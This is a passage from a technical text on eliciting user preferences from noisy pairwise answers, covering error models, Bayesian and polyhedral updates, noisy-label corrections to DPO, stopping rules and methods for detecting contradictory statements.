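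An answer within t seconds means that the options seemed at least some distance g apart, and a shorter t means a larger g. The condition therefore means that, for every g, A seemed ahead by more than g at least as often as B did. So A seemed ahead on average, and since the noise averages out to zero, A has the higher utility.

The standard noise models in economics always produce response times that meet this condition. So do the drift-diffusion models of psychology, in which a person collects evidence until it reaches a boundary. Under the stronger assumption that the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between pairs that the person never compared. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, they can predict how often the person would choose each option in a new pair. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) extends the approach to other binary answers, including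 survey answers about happiness.

An elicitation session rarely asks about the same pair more than two or three times, so a system can't check the condition for a single user. It can still record response times with no extra effort and use them as a rough guide to the size of the utility gap. They are unreliable for lapses, because someone who clicks without looking is also fast. Reading takes time too, and in the Meta studies response times had standard deviations of 3 to 8 seconds, so each answer is best compared with the same user's other answers on similar screens. Response times can show that one gap is larger than another for the same user, but they don't fix the unit of utility, so two users who take equally long may have different gaps.

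### Noise that stays with an option

Thurstone's model does not specify whether a person forms a new impression of an option for every query. If they do, the errors in different answers are independent, and the noise is specific to each comparison. But if the user has misread A's safety score, or has seen C only in a photograph taken in the rain, the error is specific to the option and recurs every time that option appears.

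The two kinds of noise give the same formula for a single comparison, but they differ when an option appears in more than one. Suppose three options are equally good. If each comparison has its own noise, the chance that a particular option beats both of the others is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If each option keeps the same error in every comparison, that chance is 1/3, because one of the three must seem best and each is equally likely to.

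The choice of error model matters when a system repeats a query. A user with a weight of 0.60 should prefer A to B, with a gap of 0.6. If σ = 1 and the noise is new each time, the chance that they choose B three times in a row is 0.27³, or 2%. If the errors are fixed for A and B, the chance is 27%, because a user who chooses B once will choose it every time. A system that assumes new noise will treat three answers of B as strong evidence that the weight is below 0.50.

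Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated the consequences with Alice. They gave each of 16 room temperatures a lasting error, as drafts in the house might, and had her compare 80 different pairs, so each temperature came up ten times on average. They then fitted two models to her answers. The model that assumed new noise in every comparison fitted the errors as if they were real preferences, so its estimated utility curve was wrong and its uncertainty was too small. The model with noise on the options avoided both problems. Because the errors were simulated to stay with the options, the experiment shows how harmful the wrong assumption can be but doesn't show how often people's errors are of this kind.

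The usual consistency check also misses errors that stay with options. If the noise lasts the whole session, the user ranks the options in a fixed order, which may be wrong, and never reverses an answer. Testing the same trade-off with different options can catch these errors. D and E differ by 3 points on each objective, just as A and B do, so the gap is again 6w − 3. If users rarely reverse their answer to A against B but often answer differently when the choice is D against E, most of the noise stays with the options.

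### Tests with simulated and real users

Lin and colleagues studied problems in which measuring each new option's scores requires an expensive experiment. In their five pilot studies, data scientists and engineers at Meta answered wrongly about 10% of the time, so the simulated users in the main experiments chose the worse option in 10% of queries, regardless of how much better the other option was. But the system that learned from these users assumed probit noise, so the experiments also tested how well a probit model works when the errors follow a different pattern.

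Lin and colleagues then repeated some of the experiments with probit errors. They set the noise to produce a 10% error rate on pairs taken from the best tenth of the options. Their proposed query strategies did as well as or better than the alternatives under both kinds of error. But the actual error rate varied from 3.0% to 20.1%, depending on the problem and on how the system chose its questions. On one problem, it was 8.0% with one strategy and 20.1% with another. An error rate from a pilot study therefore may not hold for a system that asks about options closer in value.

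Wang and colleagues argue that a constant error rate is too simple because people make more mistakes when options are close, but they didn't test this claim. They compared two ways of learning a simulated user's utility function under Gaussian noise with σ = 0, 0.1 and 0.5. One was a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting method, with a probit response model. The other was a set of eight small neural networks in which a higher score on any objective can only raise utility. The networks have no response model, and training penalizes predictions that contradict the answers.

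The networks did better than the Gaussian process at all three noise levels. The difference was largest on a vehicle-safety problem, where the range of values was only about 0.6. With σ = 0.5, a user would answer correctly 88% of the time when two options' values differ by 0.6, and 58% of the time when they differ by 0.1. The Gaussian process got much worse at this noise level, while the networks still worked reasonably well. The rule that more is better is built into the networks, so noisy answers can't damage it. In these tests, building in this rule probably mattered more than the exact formula for the noise.

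Zintgraf and colleagues tested whether the question format changes how much noise matters. In the pairwise format, the winner of each comparison faces a new option in the next one. In the ranking format, the user inserts each new option into a growing list. In the clustering format, the user picks the best option and sorts the others into groups. In 100 runs with simulated users and five objectives, the pairwise format did worst, especially at the higher of two noise levels. Ranking generally did best, although its lead over clustering was not significant at the higher noise level.

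This advantage disappeared with real people. Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk from people choosing between job offers that differed in salary, probation time and days of working from home. Each person had one minute per format and followed a written description of a fictional person's preferences, so the researchers knew the correct utilities. In that minute, people answered about 15 pairwise queries or 8 to 10 of the other kinds, and all the formats led to jobs of similar quality.

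The simulation's response model may be part of the explanation. The simulated user's noise was the same when ranking ten options as when comparing two, but real people may find the longer task harder. The simulated user also formed a new impression of every option in every query. In the pairwise format the previous winner always returns, so a real user who overrates one option may keep choosing it. The study measured neither effect. Its participants were applying someone else's preferences, and they could make different errors with their own.

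Two traffic experts in Amsterdam then used the tool to choose among 75 Pareto-optimal settings for traffic lights, with 11 objectives. They answered 22 and 20 pairwise queries before they were satisfied, but only 8 and 12 ranking queries. The two experts chose the same setting as each other after ranking but different settings after pairwise comparisons, and both preferred ranking. This fits the idea that ranking reduces noise, but with two people it could easily be a coincidence.

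### The logit model and judgements of AI outputs

Training an AI system on human judgements often means fitting a logit model to people's choices between pairs of outputs. The model's predicted error rate falls towards zero as the difference in quality grows, which is implausible for tired or distracted raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore adds a lapse rate, a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

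In the study where people judged pairs of chatbot replies again after three days, the implied error rate was about twice as high for slight preferences as for strong ones. This favours models in which the error rate depends on the gap between the options, rather than staying constant. But the evidence is weak, because a difference this large in how often people repeated their answers would arise by chance about one time in six.

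The figures don't confirm the logit model either, because it can fit any two error rates with a suitable gap for each. A stricter test uses three replies. Suppose people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 73% of the time, and reply 2 to reply 3 also 73% of the time. The logit model then predicts that they prefer reply 1 to reply 3 88% of the time, because the gaps add up. The probit model predicts 89%, so this test can't separate the two. A model with a constant error rate predicts 73%, and a model in which noise grows with difficulty may predict the same. For example, if replies 1, 2 and 3 are A, D and B, the difficulty model above predicts the same probability for all three pairs.

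In data from many raters, people who disagree can look like one person who makes errors. Suppose half the raters have a weight on speed of 0.90, half have a weight of 0.10, and nobody makes mistakes. They split evenly on every pair of A, B and C. A logit model with one utility function for everyone will assign the three policies equal utility, although B is nobody's favourite. Repeating a query to the same rater distinguishes the two cases, since these raters would never reverse an answer.

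### Choosing a model and checking its fit

Choosing between probit and logit is mostly a matter of convenience. The logit formula is easier to compute, but unlike the logit model, the probit model gives an exact formula for the posterior when used with a Gaussian process. Benavoli and Azzimonti also show that, for consistent answers, the probit model becomes the error-free model as σ approaches zero, so a designer can use it even for users who never seem to make mistakes.

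The more important decisions are whether to include lapses, whether noise grows with difficulty and whether errors stay with options. A dozen answers from one user can't settle these questions, but a pilot group's answers can. The simplest data to collect are repeated answers on pairs that are close in value and pairs that are far apart, according to each participant's estimated weight. Under a constant error rate of 0.10, people reverse their answers on 18% of repeated pairs of both kinds. Under the probit model with σ = 1, they reverse about 50% at a gap of 0.12 and 2% at a gap of 2.4. Adding a lapse rate of 0.10 raises the 2% to 11%. If pilot participants often reverse their answers on easy pairs, the model needs a lapse rate. Comparing answers on the pair A and B with answers on A and D shows whether noise grows with difficulty, and comparing answers on A and B with answers on D and E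 shows whether errors stay with options.

The designer should then test how well the fitted model predicts answers held back from fitting. The test should check the model's probabilities as well as count its correct predictions, because a model can pick the right option and still be far too confident or not confident enough. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the Gaussian process predicted the true preference in 82% to 92% of test pairs, but on average gave it a probability of only 0.62 to 0.67. They attribute this mainly to the scale problem.

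They scored the models by that average probability, which rewards overconfidence. A model that gives its predictions 80% probability, and is right 80% of the time, scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it gave the same predictions 100% probability, it would score 0.80. On all six test problems, the neural networks' score was within 0.01 of their accuracy, which suggests that they gave most predictions, including the wrong ones, a probability close to 100%. The average logarithm of the probability is a better score, because a model does best on it by giving probabilities that match how often its predictions are right. Grouping the predictions by confidence is also a useful check, since about 80% of the answers predicted with 80% confidence should turn out as predicted.

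For a single session, a reasonable default is a probit or logit model with a small lapse rate and with σ or β set mainly from the pilot group. Before recommending an option, the system can repeat the calculation with a larger σ and with errors that stay the same each time an option appears. If the best option changes, it should ask another question that separates the two candidates, preferably with options the user has not yet seen.

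## Updating beliefs from answers that may be wrong

Once a designer has chosen a response model, the system can use it to update the posterior after every answer. Alternatively, it can treat each answer as certain and delete the weights that disagree with it. The two methods give different results as soon as one answer is wrong.

### Three answers, two updates

Suppose the user's weight on speed is equally likely to be 0.30, 0.45 or 0.60. C is the best policy at 0.30, B at 0.45 and A at 0.60. The user gives three answers: A over B, then C over B, then B over C.

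The answer "A over B" fits only the weight 0.60, so the hard update deletes the other two weights. The next answer, "C over B", fits only 0.30, which the first update deleted, so no weights are left. Starting from the full range of weights doesn't help, because the first answer requires a weight above 0.50 and the second requires a weight below 0.40.

The Bayesian update uses a constant error rate of 0.10. It multiplies the probability of each weight by 0.90 if the answer fits that weight and by 0.10 if it doesn't, then divides the products by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. After "A over B" the products are 0.033, 0.033 and 0.300, and dividing by their sum gives the second row of the table.

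| Answer | Weights left by the hard update | P(0.30) | P(0.45) | P(0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| C over B | none | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| B over C | none | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The last row is the same as the second because every weight fits exactly one of the two answers about B and C, so those answers cancel out. With a constant error rate, the posterior depends only on how many answers each weight contradicts, and each contradiction divides that weight's probability by 9 relative to the others. The weight 0.60 contradicts one answer and the other two weights contradict two each, which gives odds of 9 to 1 to 1.

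After the second answer, the user's best policy is probably A or C, with only a 5% chance that it is B. If the session had to end there, B would still be the right recommendation, because at the average weight of 0.45 it is worth 6.0, compared with 5.75 for C and 5.7 for A. Recommending A would lose 1.7 points if the weight were 0.30, and recommending C would lose 1.6 if it were 0.60, while recommending B would lose at most 0.6.

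### Polyhedral methods

*Polyhedral elicitation* deletes the weights that each answer rules out. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004) developed it in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* for market research in which people choose among product descriptions. With several objectives, the possible weights fill a region with flat sides, called a polyhedron, and each answer cuts the region along a plane. The algorithm finds the region's centre and longest axis, then designs options so that the answer will cut near the centre and across that axis. Each answer therefore removes about half of the remaining region, in the direction where the weights are least certain.

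The algorithm never asks a question to which all the remaining weights imply the same answer, because that answer would remove nothing. This makes it efficient but also hides errors. After the user answers "A over B", all the remaining weights rank B above C, so the algorithm would not ask about B and C. Each question it does ask splits the region, so some weights survive either answer and the region never becomes empty.

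Suppose the user's true weight is 0.45 and "A over B" was a slip. The region now runs from 0.50 to 1, and accurate answers to later questions all push the estimate towards its lower end. The system settles near 0.50 and recommends A, and its estimate agrees with every answer the user gave. When Toubia and his co-authors used the method to help design an executive education programme, 354 people answered 12 questions each, and the centres of the final regions agreed with every answer. The method achieves this by design, as they point out, so the agreement is not evidence that nobody made a mistake.

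Toubia and colleagues therefore recommend using the cuts mainly to choose questions, and suggest that a statistical model that allows for errors can estimate the weights afterwards. They tested this on 1,000 simulated respondents who answered 16 questions. When answers were accurate and respondents were similar to one another, polyhedral questions led to correct predictions of a respondent's favourite among four products 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a standard fixed set of questions and 75% for random ones. Adapting the questions to each person's answers helped less when those answers were error-prone, with correct predictions 42% of the time for polyhedral questions and 44% for the fixed set.

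*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, the 2026 method that assumes error-free answers, needs the assumption for its main result. This is a proof that the region shrinks to the user's true weights. The 2004 method has no such proof, because successive cuts can be nearly parallel. The newer one fixes cuts at right angles to one another and then designs options that produce them. With N objectives, where N is at least 3, each round of N − 1 queries multiplies an upper bound on the size of the region by:

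√(1 − 1/(N − 1))

The proof works only if the true weights stay inside the region after every cut. One wrong answer puts them outside, and the region keeps shrinking at the same rate towards the wrong point. The method's main test used 100 simulated customers, four product features and 30 queries. With an error rate of 10%, only 4% of real customers would answer 30 queries without a mistake. The paper acknowledges that people make errors and suggests combining the method with a probabilistic model, which it predicts will need more computing time.

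Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, argue for a Bayesian update because it reduces the risk of excluding the true preferences. Later answers can then raise the probability of a weight that an early mistake made unlikely.

### Softening the update

Several methods lie between deletion and the full Bayesian update. Dimitris Bertsimas and Allison O'Hair (2013) kept the geometry of the polyhedral method but added "flip" variables, which let the system treat a limited number of past answers as reversed. With a limit of one flip, the three answers in the example rule out all weights except those above 0.50, and the system recommends A. With a limit of two, they rule out none. The method protects against a known number of mistakes of any size. Even if all the answers are correct, a limit of one flip means the system drops a weight only after it contradicts two answers,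 so the session needs roughly twice as many questions.

A *soft margin* keeps all the answers and charges a price for disagreeing with them. It looks for the weight that minimizes the total shortfall:

sum over answers of max(0, m − [u(chosen) − u(rejected)])

Here m is the margin by which the chosen option should win. For the three answers, the best weight is 0.50 if m is 0, and A and B then tie. If m is 1, the best weight is 0.67. Korhonen and colleagues instead minimize the largest violation, which would give a weight of about 0.455 and make B the best option.

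Soft margins handle slips on close questions well because the penalty for violating an answer grows with the utility gap. For the same reason, they handle a stray click on an easy question badly. If m is 0 and the answers are consistent, the total shortfall is zero for exactly the weights that the hard update keeps, so the method loses no information from good answers. But a positive margin can distort good answers. With m = 1, a single "A over B" makes the method favor weights of 0.67 or more, even if the user's weight is 0.60. The method also produces no probabilities, so the designer can't use it to decide when to stop.

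A lapse term limits the damage from stray clicks. With a lapse rate of 0.10, no single answer can change the odds between two weights by more than a factor of 19. The same limit applies to correct answers on easy questions, but the system rarely needs those. On closer questions, the lapse term weakens the evidence moderately. For example, "A over B" favours a weight of 0.60 over 0.30 by 6.3 to 1 without the term and by 4.6 to 1 with it.

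The designer can also raise the probability of each answer to a power below one before updating. With a power of 0.5, the 9 to 1 odds from each answer become 3 to 1, and the posterior after the three answers is 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60. Under a constant error rate, this is the same as assuming that 25% of answers are wrong. The adjustment is useful when answers are less independent than the model assumes. If the user has misread A's safety score, for example, three answers about A may contain little more information than one. When the answers are independent, a power of 0.5 doubles the number of answers the system needs. The adjustment also can't correct errors that all point the same way. If all weights start out equally probable, the most likely weight stays the same and only the confidence in it falls.

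### Training on wrongly labelled comparisons

In reward learning, AI developers train models on people's comparisons and usually cannot ask a rater again. One common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), uses the logit response model to train a language model on pairs of replies, one of them labelled as better. Researchers study how sensitive DPO is to errors by reversing a known share of the labels.

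One remedy changes the *loss*, the penalty that training tries to reduce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a version called robust DPO, or rDPO, which assumes that a share ε of labels is reversed:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over which labels happen to be wrong, the terms from the reversed labels cancel, leaving the loss on the correct label. But the result becomes less stable as ε rises. At ε = 0.10, the two losses are multiplied by 1.125 and −0.125. At 0.40, the multipliers are 3 and −2, so the result depends heavily on which labels are wrong. At 0.50, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

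Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much such corrections increase estimation error when the labels are right. They calculated this error relative to the true preference weights, which were known in their simulations.

| Method | Error, all labels correct | Average error, 10–40% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without correction | 0.162 | 0.632 |
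| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.406 |
| Constant error rate in the likelihood | 0.311 | 0.385 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 0.178 | 0.381 |

The last method in the table, which they propose, gives each comparison a reliability between 0 and 1. At 1 the comparison counts in full, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 it counts as reversed. A penalty keeps the reliability at exactly 1 unless the model clearly disagrees with the label, so the method loses little on clean data. The two methods above it assume a positive error rate for every comparison, which roughly doubles or triples their error when no labels are wrong.

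The corrections for noisy labels help less with choosing an option than they appear to in the table. Random reversals make the estimated preferences look weaker, and the corrections mostly restore their strength. They hardly improve the direction of the estimated weights, meaning their relative sizes across objectives. The angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.383 radians for plain DPO and 0.374 to 0.383 for the corrected methods, against 0.150 with correct labels. The ranking of options depends only on this direction, so none of the corrections would have improved the rankings much. They helped more when the reversed labels were all on easy comparisons, where reliability weighting reduced the angle from 0.150 to 0.092.

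Luo and colleagues then trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons. A separate AI model compared its replies with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the replies were equally good. With 30% of the labels reversed, plain DPO won 34.5% and rDPO 40.0%. Conservative DPO, which treats every label as partly reversed, won 29.9%, although the researchers had given both it and rDPO the true error rate. Reliability weighting won 55.1%, and PLC-DPO, which sorts comparisons into probably correct, reversed and tied, won 54.0%.

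Part of the advantage of the two best methods, PLC-DPO and reliability weighting, may come from training less strongly on comparisons whose labels the model gives a low probability, whether or not those labels are wrong. The details suggest that the methods do not succeed by finding wrong labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections almost evenly over all pairs, reversed or not, and did as well as reliability weighting, which was more selective. At least half of the comparisons that reliability weighting marked as suspect had correct labels. Both methods also beat plain DPO when the researchers had reversed no labels.

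Results for the simpler corrections vary between datasets. In *CompassDPO* (2026), a study of safety training with up to 30% of labels reversed, rDPO and conservative DPO slowed the decline in quality, but both still got noticeably worse at high error rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss function in which the chance of a reversed label depends on the pair. This is more realistic if raters make more errors on close pairs, but the correction depends on how accurately it models which pairs people get wrong.

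Any method is also limited in how well it can identify a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues prove that even if a system knows the true preferences, but starts with no idea whether a given label has been reversed, its chance of misjudging that label is at least the logit model's probability that a person picks the worse option of the pair. For a user with a weight of 0.60 and β = 1.8, this minimum is 25% for an answer about A and B. It is about 1% when the utility gap is 2.4. A system can therefore identify mistakes on easy questions, but on close ones, trusting every answer slightly less works better than searching for the wrong one.

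### When the assumed error rate is wrong

Suppose the user's weight is either 0.30 or 0.60, and the system asks the user to choose between A and B until one of the weights has a probability of 95%. The system assumes an error rate of 5%, but the user's real rate is 20%. A single answer gives odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%, so the system stops after one question. It will be wrong 20% of the time, four times as often as the reported probability implies.

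In the opposite case, the system assumes an error rate of 20% and the real rate is 5%. Each answer multiplies the odds by only 4, so one answer gives 80% confidence and two that agree give 94%. The system continues until one weight is three answers ahead, which takes between three and four questions on average. Its real chance of error is then about 1 in 7,000. The user has answered at least three times as many questions as necessary, and may have started to answer carelessly as a result.

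Underestimating the error rate is usually the more serious mistake, because the session ends with a confident, possibly wrong recommendation that nobody has a reason to check. Overestimating it wastes time, but the user will notice. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a rate on the high side, unless sessions are already so long that people give up.

A better solution is to treat the error rate as unknown and update it as well. In the three-answer example, suppose that rates of 5% and 20% are equally likely at the start. After the user contradicts themselves about B and C, the probability of the higher rate rises to 79%, so the system treats all three answers as less reliable. The posterior probability of a weight of 0.60 is then 0.72, compared with 0.90 if the rate were fixed at 5% and 0.67 if it were fixed at 20%.

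The shape of the response model matters as much as the error rate. For the same three answers, a probit model with σ = 1 gives a posterior of 0.12, 0.43 and 0.45, because a user with a weight of 0.45 finds A and B nearly equal and would often choose A. The expected utilities of A and B differ by less than 0.01 under this model, while A leads by 0.35 under the constant error rate. In this case the system should ask another question before recommending anything.

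### Another question, or stop

A system that uses hard updates can stop asking questions when one option is best at every remaining weight. With a posterior, the system can compare the value of another question with the effort of answering it. Under the constant error rate, A has an 82% chance of being the best policy after the three answers, and recommending it loses 0.18 points on average. If the system repeats the question about A and B, there is a 25% chance that the user now says B. All three weights would then be equally likely again, and B would be the better recommendation by 0.3 points. Repeating the question would therefore improve the recommendation by about 0.07 points on average. Asking about B and C again would improve it by 0.05.

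Asking about A and C is also worth 0.07 points under the constant error rate, because it separates the same weights, among these three, as asking about A and B. Under the probit model it is worth 0.18 points, against 0.13 for the repeat, because the options are further apart at the weights that matter and the answer is more reliable. A new question also avoids repeating an error that stays with an option. The main reason to repeat a query is to learn the error rate, which the system needs early in the session, before it decides how much to trust the other answers.

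Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, derive a stopping rule for a different kind of answer, in which users state how many times better one option is than another. Their model assumes normally distributed errors in the logarithm of each ratio. After every answer, the system estimates a score for each option and calculates an upper limit on the probability that the current leader isn't the best:

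P(leader is not best) ≤ sum over rivals of F(−gap / (s√R))

The gap is the leader's estimated lead over a rival, and s is the estimated size of the errors. F is the cumulative probability of a Student's t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but allows for uncertainty about s. R measures how indirectly the user has compared the two options, and is calculated like electrical resistance, with each answer as a wire of resistance 1. For example, R is 1 if the user has compared A and B once, and 2 if they have instead compared A with C and C with B.

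The same arithmetic applies to repeated questions, although the system in the study asked about each pair at most once. A second comparison of A and B adds a wire in parallel and reduces R from 1 to 0.5. Comparing A with C and C with B instead takes two more questions and reduces R only to 0.67. Repeating the question is therefore the faster way to find out whether the user prefers A or B, provided the errors in the two answers are independent.

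The bound still holds when the system uses earlier answers to choose each question. The posterior already includes those answers, and the system has no other information about the user's preferences, so its choice of question adds none. However, the bound describes the posterior, and it depends on the assumed error distribution and the starting assumption about the size of the errors.

When two options are nearly tied, proving which one is best can take many questions for little benefit. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore also give a bound on the probability of losing more than a chosen percentage by picking the leading option. In their simulations, the system stopped when the probability of a loss above 5% was at most 10%, or after 22 extra questions for 11 options and 30 for 15.

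| Options | True size of errors | Average extra questions | Sessions that met the bound | Of these, share with a loss above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 16.4 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.50 | 18.2 | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 23.7 | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 26.6 | 28% | 9.5% |

The last column stays below the promised 10%, although with the largest errors the margin of uncertainty extends above 10%. These simulations assumed an error size of 0.6, larger than any of the true values. When the researchers lowered the assumption to 0.3 and the true size was 0.5, the system stopped earlier and the share of excessive losses rose to 17.1–17.7%. When the true size was 0.15, the cautious assumption produced almost no excessive losses, but about 30% of sessions ran to the maximum. The simulated answers followed the model that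 the bound assumes, so results could be worse with real users, whose errors may not be independent.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also tried a guarantee that needs no probabilities. If an option wins all its direct comparisons by a large enough margin, it must also come first once the user has compared every pair. In the simulations, an option that won all its direct comparisons was the overall winner in 83% to 96% of cases. With 11 or more options, however, the guarantee covered at most 0.2% of these cases, so a stopping rule that protects against the worst possible pattern of errors would almost never end the session.

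Many sessions in the table reached the question limit without meeting the bound, including 72% of those with 15 options and the largest errors. The system still names a leader then, but it should tell the user that the session ended because it reached the limit.

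## Finding and resolving contradictory statements

A posterior never rules out every set of weights, so a system that uses one can accept two contradictory statements without anyone noticing. Its confidence falls, but the designer doesn't learn why. The user may have made a mistake, or no weighted sum may describe what the user wants.

Suppose a user says that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. No utility function fits this cycle, so the user either made a mistake or isn't following a fixed ranking. Now suppose the user says only that C is better than A and A is better than B. A utility function that gives C 3 points, A 2 and B 1 fits these statements. But no weighted sum of the options' attributes does, because the first statement requires a weight on speed below 0.455 and the second a weight above 0.50. In this case, the user may be right both times, and a weighted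 sum may be the wrong formula for their preferences.

A person who follows a steady rule can also have preferences that form a cycle. In *Preference elicitation for MCDA*, Mousseau (2008) describes a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky with five gambles. The first paid $5 with a probability of 7/24, and each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before but had a probability of winning 1/24 higher. Most subjects preferred each gamble to the next one, but preferred the last to the first. This fits the threshold rule described earlier, in which a person ignores small differences until they add up. Subjects were reluctant to admit that their preferences were circular, even after an explicit check. Tversky chose subjects who had shown signs of the pattern in a pretest, so the experiment doesn't show how common it is.

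### The epsilon program

The method that Korhonen and colleagues used to fit weights, which makes the smallest margin of victory, ε, as large as possible, also detects contradictions. As Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, explain, a preference for one option over another becomes a linear constraint on the weights when utility is a weighted sum. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with hundreds of statements. For C over A and A over B, it is:

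maximize ε, subject to 5 − 11w ≥ ε and 6w − 3 ≥ ε

The best ε is −3/17 (about −0.18), at w = 8/17 (about 0.47). Because it isn't positive, no weight satisfies both statements.

Solving the program also produces a proof of the contradiction. If we multiply the first margin by 6/17 and the second by 11/17 and add them, w cancels and −3/17 remains. Suppose the user takes 17 trips, choosing C over A for six and A over B for the other eleven. The chosen policies total 117 points of speed and 81 of safety. The rejected ones total 120 and 84, which is higher on both objectives, so they score better whatever the weights.

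A designer could show this argument to the user, who may have a good reply. The argument adds up scores over many trips, and a user who judges each trip separately has no reason to accept the total. That user's statements are consistent with each other, even though they don't fit a weighted sum.

ε alone doesn't distinguish this case from a cycle. Adding the statement "B over C" leaves ε at −0.18, because B beats C by 0.35 at a weight of 0.47. To tell the cases apart, the designer can run the program again with less restrictive utility functions. One version gives speed and safety each a rising curve, and another lets each policy have any utility. Both use a scale from 0 to 1, so only the signs of ε are comparable with the first column.

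| Statements | ε, weighted sum | ε, one curve per objective | ε, any number per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A, A over B | −0.18 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The same, and B over C | −0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking fits once the utility function can be nonlinear. The curves that fit it best give no value to a middling score of 6 on either objective, as if the user cared only about being very fast or very safe. No utility function can give all three preferences in the cycle a positive margin, because the margins always add up to zero.

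### Which statements conflict

After a longer session, the designer also needs to know which statements to look at. Suppose a user has made five, using the policies D = (8, 4) and E = (5, 7) as well:

| | Statement | Weight on speed it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B | above 0.50 |
| 2 | C over A | below 0.455 |
| 3 | B over C | above 0.40 |
| 4 | E over D | below 0.50 |
| 5 | E over C | above 0.33 |

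The epsilon program again returns −0.18, the size of the worst conflict. To find which statements conflict, we can look for a *minimal contradictory subset*, a set of statements that cannot all hold but becomes consistent if we remove any one of them. Under a weighted sum, there are two here, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. A simple way to find one is to delete each statement in turn, restoring it if the remaining statements are consistent.

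Minimal contradictory subsets of a user's statements are usually small enough to fit on a screen. When preferences are modeled as a weighted sum of N objectives, none of these subsets has more than N statements. A user with four objectives and fifty answers would never need to look at more than four answers to see one contradiction.

The *largest consistent subset* is what remains after removing as few statements as possible to eliminate all contradictions. Here the system only needs to remove statement 1, which appears in both conflicts. The other four allow weights from 0.40 to 0.455. Economists use the same idea to measure how rational a set of choices is. The Houtman-Maks index, introduced in 1985, is the size of the largest subset of a person's choices that some utility function can explain. For this user, the index divided by the number of choices is 4/5.

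The economists' version doesn't assume that utility is a weighted sum. Statements 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, so without a formula for utility, removing any one of them restores consistency. Only the weighted sum singles out statement 1 as the mistake. If that formula is wrong, the system will attribute the wrong mistake to the user.

### Saaty's consistency ratio

Some methods ask for stronger statements, such as "safety is twice as important as speed". The best known is the *analytic hierarchy process*, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The user compares every pair of objectives on a scale from 1 to 9, and the system arranges the answers in a square table. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, equals the number of objectives n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger if they aren't. Saaty turned this into a consistency index and divided it by the average index of randomly filled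 tables, RI:

consistency ratio = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI

Saaty's rule is to accept the answers if the ratio is at most 0.10 and otherwise ask the user to reconsider.

With three objectives the eigenvalue has a simple formula. Add comfort to speed and safety, and suppose that safety is x times as important as speed, speed is y times as important as comfort, and safety is z times as important as comfort. Consistency requires z = xy. Otherwise:

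λ = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of z/(xy)

Saaty's consistency ratio measures how much a user's pairwise comparisons contradict each other. Suppose a user says that objective A is 2 times as important as B, B is 3 times as important as C, and A is 2 times as important as C. The first two answers imply that A is 6 times as important as C, so the third contradicts them. The largest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix is λ = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of 2/6, or about 0.69. This gives λ ≈ 3.136 and a consistency index, (λ − 3)/2, of 0.068. Dividing the index by 0.58, Saaty's random index for three objectives, gives a ratio of 0.117, which is above his usual limit of 0.10.

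| Safety to speed | Speed to comfort | Safety to comfort | Consistency ratio | Saaty's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | accept |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.117 | reconsider |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.101 | reconsider |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1/1.2 | 0.029 | accept |

The last user says that safety matters slightly more than speed, speed slightly more than comfort, and comfort slightly more than safety. These judgements form a cycle, yet they easily pass the test. Mirosław Kwiesielewicz and Ewa van Uden showed in 2004 that contradictory judgements of this kind can pass. The second user's judgements fail the test even though they rank the objectives without a cycle. The user in the third row may have been perfectly consistent, since a consistent answer would be 5 × 5 = 25 and the scale stops at 9.

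The threshold is a rule of thumb. It compares the user's inconsistency with that of someone answering at random, but doesn't show whether the inconsistency affects the decision. Saaty later recommended 0.05 for three objectives and 0.08 for four, but the cycle in the table would still pass. The RI also depends on the simulation used to estimate it, and later estimates for three objectives are close to 0.52, which would raise the second user's ratio to 0.13. To judge whether the answers are good enough to act on, a designer would do better to estimate the size of the errors and calculate the chance that the leading option isn't the best, as in the previous section's stopping rule.

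### Dropping, weakening or enlarging

Once the system has found a contradiction, it can propose ways out. Vincent Mousseau and colleagues published algorithms for this in 2003. They calculate several alternative sets of statements whose removal would make the rest consistent, starting with the smallest, and let the decision maker choose. One way to do this is to add a switch yᵢ to each constraint, which is 0 if the system keeps statement i and 1 if it drops it:

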